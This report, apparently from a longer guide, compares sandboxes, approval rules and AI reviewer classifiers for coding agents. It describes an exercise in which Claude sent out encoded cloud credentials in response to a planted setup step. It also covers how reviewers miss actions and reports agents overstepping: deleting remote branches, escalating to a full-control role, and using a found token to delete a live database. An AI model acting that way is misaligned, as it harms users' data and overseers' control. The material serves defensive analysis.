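In Claude Code, a user can turn on the sandbox and also choose `bypassPermissions`, the mode that skips approval prompts. With both on, if a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can rerun it outside without asking. The proxy also lets commands connect to hosts that aren't on the allowlist, unless the user or an administrator has locked the list. A user might see that the sandbox is on and wrongly assume that it still confines the agent. Strict sandbox mode prevents the reruns, but the user has to turn it on separately.

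### Broad permission rules

Users can also keep the prompts but save rules that approve whole groups of commands. When a user repeatedly approves similar commands, Claude Code offers to save a rule so that it doesn't have to ask again. A rule for one exact command prevents few prompts, so users end up approving `curl` with any web address or `python` with any script.

UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 files of saved Claude Code permissions that developers had published on GitHub. It found these rules, among others:

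| Command approved with any arguments | Share of files | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | 29.0% | Search for files, delete them or run other programs on them |
| `rm` | 22.2% | Delete files |
| `curl` | 21.3% | Download from or upload to a website |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Send changes to a shared copy of the project |
| `python` | 14.5% | Run any Python program |
| `node` | 14.4% | Run any JavaScript program |
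| `bash` | 2.6% | Run any shell command |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule that forbade anything.

These are actual settings, so they are better evidence than people's recollections. But developers normally keep this file private, so those who published it may be less careful than average. One developer may also have published several files. Anthropic says that many of its own users also set up blanket rules for convenience, but it gives no percentage.

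A saved approval rule can weaken a sandbox that the user turns on later. According to Anthropic, a rule that approves a command also approves rerunning it outside the sandbox. Suppose Ana saved a rule for `curl` last year. If the sandbox now blocks a `curl` upload to an unapproved site, Claude can rerun the upload outside the sandbox without prompting her. About a fifth of the developers in UpGuard's study of approval rules had a rule that would allow this, but UpGuard didn't check whether they used a sandbox.

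Saved approvals have also leaked credentials. Claude Code may save the full text of an approved command, including any password or token, in a permissions file. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a search of about 46,500 npm packages. Of these, 428 included the permissions file by accident, and 33 of the files contained credentials.

### Approving whatever the agent asks

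A user who keeps the sandbox and never saves a broad rule can still undo much of its protection by approving every request to leave it. The best evidence on this habit is a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), *From Delegation to Action Approval*, which asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without looking closely. Overall, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was 36% for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, and 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files.

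Developers who check an agent's code carefully aren't much more careful about its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who hadn't (43%), and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that some developers may watch the agent's output and interrupt it instead of closely reviewing each action, which fits Anthropic's finding about experienced users.

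Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could access.

Wu and colleagues recruited people for their survey through social media and a paid survey service, so the sample doesn't represent all developers. They relied on self-reports and didn't ask about allowlists. They asked about approvals in general, so the figures may differ for requests to leave a sandbox. A user who sees only a few such requests a day might read them more carefully, or might assume that the sandbox makes everything safe.

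People's approval decisions also depend on the situation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Participants were more comfortable approving limited, low-risk access than access that involved sensitive data, destructive actions or anything outside the task. But time pressure and trust in the agent affected how closely they checked requests. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and shouldn't count as a lasting preference. This is a problem for products that offer to turn repeated approvals into permanent rules, because the offer comes when the user is most tired of the prompts.

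In an experiment by Yan, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

### Moving the work elsewhere

Sometimes users leave the sandbox on and do the blocked step themselves. If `git push` fails over SSH, Magpie suggests running it in an ordinary terminal or typing it at Claude Code's own command prompt, where commands usually run outside the sandbox. This is reasonable for one familiar command, but riskier if the user pastes in a long script that the agent wrote, because the script then runs with all the user's permissions.

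Others switch to a mode or product with fewer limits. The user who complained on Cursor's forum calls the sandbox a "useless obstacle" to running tests and cloud tools, and has long used a list of approved commands instead. Cursor's representative replied that agents also edit files and run scripts through shell commands, which can affect the whole computer if the model makes a mistake, and asked for examples of what had failed.

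Agents with no sandbox are easy to find. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, reports that OpenCode doesn't include an operating-system sandbox. By default, OpenCode allows actions inside the project but asks for permission before reaching outside it or reading `.env` files, which often contain secrets. It decides when to ask by checking the text of each command, and a script can get around this check.

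No study seems to have counted how many people switch products to avoid a sandbox. Switching wouldn't take much effort, since 91% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues already used at least two agents, and 74% used at least three.

### Smaller exceptions and ready-made lists

Vendors have tried to make it easier to grant one extra permission than to turn off the whole sandbox. Zed's agent can request write access to a single folder, as with Ana's log. If a tool needs one more folder or host, Anthropic recommends that Claude Code users add it to the sandbox's settings and keep the tool inside the sandbox.

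Claude Code can also exclude particular commands from the sandbox, but this removes all limits on them. Anthropic gives the example of `docker compose`, which reads a project file that describes which containers to start. Claude can edit that file, so it could define a container that exposes Ana's whole home folder, then start it outside the sandbox. An exclusion may still be the only practical choice for a tool like `gh`, which doesn't work inside the sandbox on a Mac.

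Claude Code runs a command line outside the sandbox only if every command in it is excluded, so that an excluded command can't take others out with it. If Ana excludes `docker compose`, the line `npm ci && docker compose build` still runs in the sandbox, because she hasn't excluded npm. This check also causes new failures. Magpie's developers found that `gh` works when the agent runs it alone but fails when the agent passes its output to another program to shorten it. Even a backtick in the text of a comment can keep the command inside the sandbox. Magpie gives the agent detailed instructions for writing its `gh` commands and, after a failure, displays a hint about the likely cause.

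Other products have copied the option to run commands outside the sandbox. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, the company's command-line coding agent can ask to run a command on the host if it is incompatible with the sandbox. If the user turns this option off, the command fails unless it is on a list of exclusions.

GitHub, Cursor and OpenAI all offer ready-made allowlists that cover common package sources, so a new user doesn't have to work out which hosts `npm install` needs. These lists prevent many failures on the first day, but they don't help with a database driver that ignores the proxy or a cache outside the workspace.

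Developers may accept firm limits if the limits cause fewer interruptions. Wu and colleagues asked what would make people give agents more autonomy. In 60 of the 175 usable answers, people asked for boundaries such as permissions, security safeguards or protection for sensitive data, and in 34 they asked for ways to contain or undo mistakes, including sandboxes.

### Rules that users can't change

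Claude Code normally combines settings from the user, the project and the administrator, so a developer can add folders or domains to a company's list. Administrators can prevent this by locking parts of the policy. If they require the sandbox and forbid reruns outside it, Claude Code also ignores any project settings that would loosen the sandbox, including exclusions. Another setting makes the proxy allow only the domains on the administrator's list and refuse all others without prompting the user.

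The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists two further controls against these workarounds. One disables `bypassPermissions` mode. The other makes Claude Code accept permission rules only from the administrator, so a developer's old rule approving every `curl` command no longer applies.

Claude Code has a setting that makes it exit when the sandbox can't start. On native Windows it then exits every time, so the company has to set up WSL2 for developers who use Windows. The setting makes a missing sandbox an obvious problem that someone has to fix, but until then those developers can't use Claude Code and may turn to another agent, unless the company controls that as well.

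### OpenAI's rules for its own staff

On 8 May 2026, OpenAI published part of the configuration it uses for Codex on its employees' computers. It wanted everyday, low-risk work to go ahead without interruption and riskier actions to stop for review. Alongside its ban on full-access mode, it chose other settings that prevent many of the failures that might make someone want that mode:

| Setting | What it does | Failure or workaround it addresses |
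|---|---|---|
| Permitted sandbox modes | Rules out full-access mode | Turning the sandbox off |
| Extra writable folder | Lets Codex write anywhere in `~/development` | Failed writes to a neighbouring project |
| Local connections | Let Codex interact with programs on the same computer | Tests that use a local server |
| Network lists | Allow OpenAI's own sites and a Microsoft login page, block `pastebin.com` and require approval for unfamiliar domains | Unrestricted internet access |
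| Cached web search | Provides text from OpenAI's index instead of live pages | Opening the network just to look something up |
| Command rules | Let certain read-only `gh` and `kubectl` commands run outside the sandbox without approval | Repeated requests for routine information |

OpenAI enforces the sandbox modes, network policy and search setting as requirements that employees can't override. It distributes them through its cloud service, a Mac management system and files on each computer. The same rules apply in the Codex app, command-line program and code editor extension. OpenAI can still try different settings with particular teams, so it can relax a rule only for people who need it.

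The exceptions create risks. Making all of `~/development` writable means that a mistaken deletion could destroy every project an employee keeps there. The rule for `kubectl get` only lets Codex look up information about servers, but that information can include stored passwords if the employee's account has permission to read them. OpenAI evidently considers these risks acceptable in return for fewer interruptions. It also keeps other limits in place. The network policy makes it harder for a sandboxed command to send a password to an unfamiliar site, and employees have to log in to Codex through the company's ChatGPT workspace, so their activity appears in its records.

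Employees still have to handle some requests. The published list of approved domains doesn't include npm's registry, for instance, so under those settings alone, `npm install` would need approval to download a package. A second agent reviews many of the requests to go beyond the sandbox, so fewer reach a person, and OpenAI uses its logs to find where the configuration needs adjusting. Few smaller companies have staff to do that, so most would probably have to rely on the vendor's ready-made lists or on developers who report what breaks.

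## Is an enforced boundary better than a model that reviews each action?

OpenAI protects its staff's computers with both a sandbox that sets limits and a second agent that reviews requests to go beyond them. Most of the disagreement is over which protection people should get by default.

### Three positions

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model allows or blocks Claude Code's actions. Willison wrote that he was unconvinced by AI-based protection against prompt injection because a model's verdicts aren't fully predictable. He wanted his agents to run in a sandbox by default, with fixed limits on files and network connections. He also noted that auto mode's default rules let the agent install the Python packages a project lists. If the list doesn't specify exact versions, the agent may download a release that an attacker has just tampered with.

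Trębacz and colleagues, making OpenAI's case for review, argue that repeated permission requests from a sandbox drive users to switch to full-access mode, set broad approval rules or approve requests carelessly, so a second agent should answer most of the requests. They keep the reviewer separate because the working agent is trying to finish a task and may treat a refusal as one more obstacle. They don't propose review as a substitute for the boundary, and OpenAI's guide to the feature, *Auto-review*, warns that it is "not a deterministic security guarantee".

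Anthropic originally left the decision to the user. It reasoned that most people using Claude Code were developers who could judge a request themselves, because they could read shell commands, knew what `rm -rf` does and already ran `npm install` on untrusted packages several times a week. Cursor still offers a version of this in its Run Everything mode, which is for people who accept the risk and want no prompts.

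All three companies now combine these approaches, but their products start in different places:

| Product | Sandbox at first use | Who judges riskier actions at first use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, on individual and Team plans | Off | A classifier |
| Codex | On | The user, unless they turn on Auto-review |
| Cursor, in its recommended mode | On for commands that can run in it | A classifier, and sometimes the user |

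On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on those plans, so a new user gets the reviewer without the sandbox.

### A theft that the user requested

A reviewer can fail even when it understands a command, as an Anthropic exercise in February 2026 shows. A researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that read like ordinary setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read `~/.aws/credentials`, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts.

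Defences against prompt injection usually check whether the agent is doing what the user asked. Here it was, because the instruction to send the file came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing.

File and network limits don't depend on anyone's intent, so they would work even if the user really wanted to send the file. Under Claude Code's usual sandbox settings, commands can read the credentials file, so the network limit would have to stop the theft.

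The result is limited evidence because it comes from one prompt repeated 25 times, not 25 different attacks, and it predates auto mode. Reviewers can also apply some rules regardless of the user's wishes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

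A hard deny might well have stopped the February theft, but only if the classifier had detected it. The file was encoded, and the step was buried among harmless ones. A network block doesn't depend on detecting a theft. OpenAI's reviewer may be easier to trick this way, because Trębacz and colleagues designed it to approve some risky actions when the user explicitly requests them.

### Actions that no fixed rule separates

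Suppose Ana asks her agent to "clean up old branches" in the shop's git project, meaning the ones on her laptop. The agent deletes the branches on GitHub whose names match a pattern, including a colleague's unfinished work. Anthropic recorded a similar incident among its own staff. A sandbox that lets the agent update GitHub will probably also let it delete branches there, but whether the deletion is right depends on what Ana meant.

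A reviewer can compare the action with the request. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. It doesn't see Claude's explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't see the files and web pages Claude has read, because they might contain planted instructions. In Ana's case, the classifier should block the deletion because her request was vague and the action is hard to undo.

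Cursor gives its classifier more information by letting it read files on the user's computer, such as a script the agent is trying to run. This should help the classifier predict what the script will do, but presumably also exposes it to text an attacker wrote. Users can add guidance in plain English, for instance that every command for Amazon's cloud should go to them first.

Anthropic gives two more examples from its own offices. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. The cloud service would accept a request for either role, so a list of permitted domains couldn't block one and allow the other. Auto mode blocked Claude's action in both examples.

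A reviewer might also have helped PocketOS, whose agent ran into a credentials problem, searched for another token and used it to delete the live database. Searching for spare credentials is one of the behaviours Anthropic's classifier is meant to block. But a reviewer can also misjudge an action, as in the April 2026 project rewrite, when Codex's reviewing agent approved the command that deleted the whole project.

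### How well the reviewers perform

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user would want. That figure comes from the company's March tests on 52 real examples, of which the classifier missed about nine. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had approved the action. For example, one user said "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code.

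Anthropic could have chosen a lower miss rate by using only the first stage of its classifier, a quick filter. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage, which reasons more slowly about whatever the filter flags, raised the misses to 17% but cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked to 0.4%, or from 850 to 40 in every 10,000.

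Newer results are better, although they come from different tests. In a study that Anthropic published in August, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (14%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

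Auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers refused, and another 800 that they approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed, and 110 got past both. A tired person checking after the classifier would have added very little. But the testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Ana would.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The reviewer may not account for the entire gap, because a model graded the sessions and people who choose auto mode may do different work.

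Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it in response. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

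That comparison is weaker evidence about the reviewers than it seems. Attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. Auto-review seems to have made a larger difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in full-access mode. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results came out.

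Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own tests, which used artificial cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. People and AI systems trying to defeat it still found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

Most of these studies compare a reviewer model with a person clicking through prompts, or with no review at all. None compares auto mode with Claude Code's sandbox. The studies are good evidence that Anthropic was right to stop relying on manual approval, but they don't show that a reviewer model is a better default than an enforced boundary.

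### What a miss rate means over many actions

A reviewer that catches nine dangerous actions in ten sounds reliable until the agent attempts several. If the reviewer misses a share *m* of dangerous actions, and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The last column applies this to ten dangerous actions:

| Test | Share missed | Chance that at least one of ten gets through |
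|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 17% | 84% |
| Anthropic, commands shown to testers | 11% | 69% |
| OpenAI, artificial overeager actions | 9.7% | 64% |
| Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode | 7% | 52% |
| OpenAI, artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | 7% |

An agent may take a long time to attempt ten dangerous actions, because nearly everything it does is harmless. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the reviewer denied seven. If all seven were dangerous and the reviewer catches 90.3% of such actions, it would miss about 0.75 per 10,000 actions. One developer might not notice a problem for months, but a company whose agents take a million actions a week would have about 75 misses a week, though probably few would do lasting damage.

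The independence assumption is unsafe because attackers can change an instruction until one version works. Anthropic reports that single prompt-injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time in one benchmark, but attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5% to 6% of the time. These figures measure the model's own resistance, not a reviewer's, but the same tactic should work against a reviewer.

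An enforced boundary doesn't become less reliable with repeated attempts. If the kernel blocks writes outside `~/shop`, it blocks the thousandth attempt just as it blocked the first. But an attacker who finds a gap, such as an upload through an approved domain, can use it every time.

This suggests using the boundary for whatever the agent never needs and the reviewer for the rest. Codex works roughly like this, since only 720 of those 10,000 actions reached the reviewer. But the reviewer didn't check the other 9,280, so it couldn't have blocked one that ruined a file in the workspace. Auto mode similarly lets Claude edit project files without running the classifier, on the grounds that the user can check those changes through version control.

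### When the answer changes

A user's expertise matters less than Anthropic first assumed. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures, although most of them could presumably understand the commands. In March, Anthropic conceded that someone who carefully checks every action might be worse off with auto mode. That is probably still true, but few people seem to keep checking that carefully.

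Users are more discerning about larger decisions, and they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Ana may therefore make a better-informed choice if she decides once which folders, sites and plans to allow, before the agent starts sending her commands to approve.

People who can't read shell commands are less able to judge whether to approve them, so Anthropic gave Claude Cowork a boundary that is always on. Anthropic still uses review as well, and in October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps.

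Weaker models need the boundary more, which is partly why Willison built his external sandboxes. He accepts that auto mode and Auto-review appear to work well, but they are features of particular products, so someone using a different model and harness may have no reviewer. A sandbox still protects that person because it doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

Stronger models make better reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and at working out what the user wanted. But stronger models are also better at finding ways around a restriction, so a boundary is still needed. Cursor uses small models for its classifier, probably because a review before each risky action has to be quick and cheap. The reviewer may then be much weaker than the agent it checks.

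The answer depends mostly on what the agent can reach. Suppose Ana's agent works in a temporary copy of the shop with test data and no real passwords. If the reviewer misses a harmful action, she might lose an hour, so a reviewer alone may be enough. If the same agent holds the key to the live customer database, a single miss could end the business. It then makes sense to withhold the key or replace it with a read-only one. Where a task requires changes to live systems, Anthropic still tells users to review Claude's actions themselves.

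### Who should set the default

People who never compare these options get the default, and many of those who do choose pick something riskier. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in `bypassPermissions`, the mode that skips approval prompts, though some of these may run inside a sandbox or container. Anthropic uses such figures to argue that the vendor should provide a safer default. Users who have set a different default keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

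In May 2026, Cursor stopped offering new users its Ask Every Time mode, although they can still get the same behavior with an empty allowlist. OpenAI requires its own employees to use the sandbox but lets customers choose full-access mode.

Vendors can expect users to trust a default only if outsiders can inspect it. Willison (2026) complained in May that sandbox makers rarely document their work thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust a sandbox, and praised Anthropic for explaining its own. The complaint applies at least as much to models that review actions, because nobody can predict every decision a classifier will make by reading its instructions.

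Governments have so far recommended combining protections rather than choosing between them. The most detailed advice for organisations is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It recommends isolating agents to limit the damage from a failure and having a second agent check new tasks against policy. It also recommends that a person approve high-stakes actions.

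The agencies also tell organisations to make systems "fail-safe by default", by which they mean that an agent should stop and consult a person when it is uncertain. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term to mean starting with no access. The agencies come closer to that older principle when they say that nobody should give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks. Full-access mode on a work laptop would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

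Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published interim guidance in August, after several incidents in which AI systems took unapproved actions. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the centre called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. The guidance also tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, and not to rely on safety features built into the model, according to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026). This advice favours limits outside the model, but the centre expects to replace the guidance with a formal version.

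American agencies issued two sets of voluntary advice in October, neither aimed at the default settings of coding agents. In the first, the agencies urge developers of the most advanced models to strengthen their testing sandboxes (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The second lists ten practices for preparing for and handling incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

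A more specific standard may come from NIST, the US standards agency, which asked for comments on the security of AI agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* counts more than 80 substantive replies received in March. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that security worries were holding back the use of agents. Commenters wanted the government to offer practical guidance and promote standards.

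NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls for AI. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which took its new name from a September executive order, lists single agents and groups of agents among the planned subjects. In October 2026, the only outline available for download there covered predictive AI, which makes forecasts and doesn't run commands. No government appears to have required coding agents to start with a sandbox on, so a company that wants that rule has to set it in its own managed policy.
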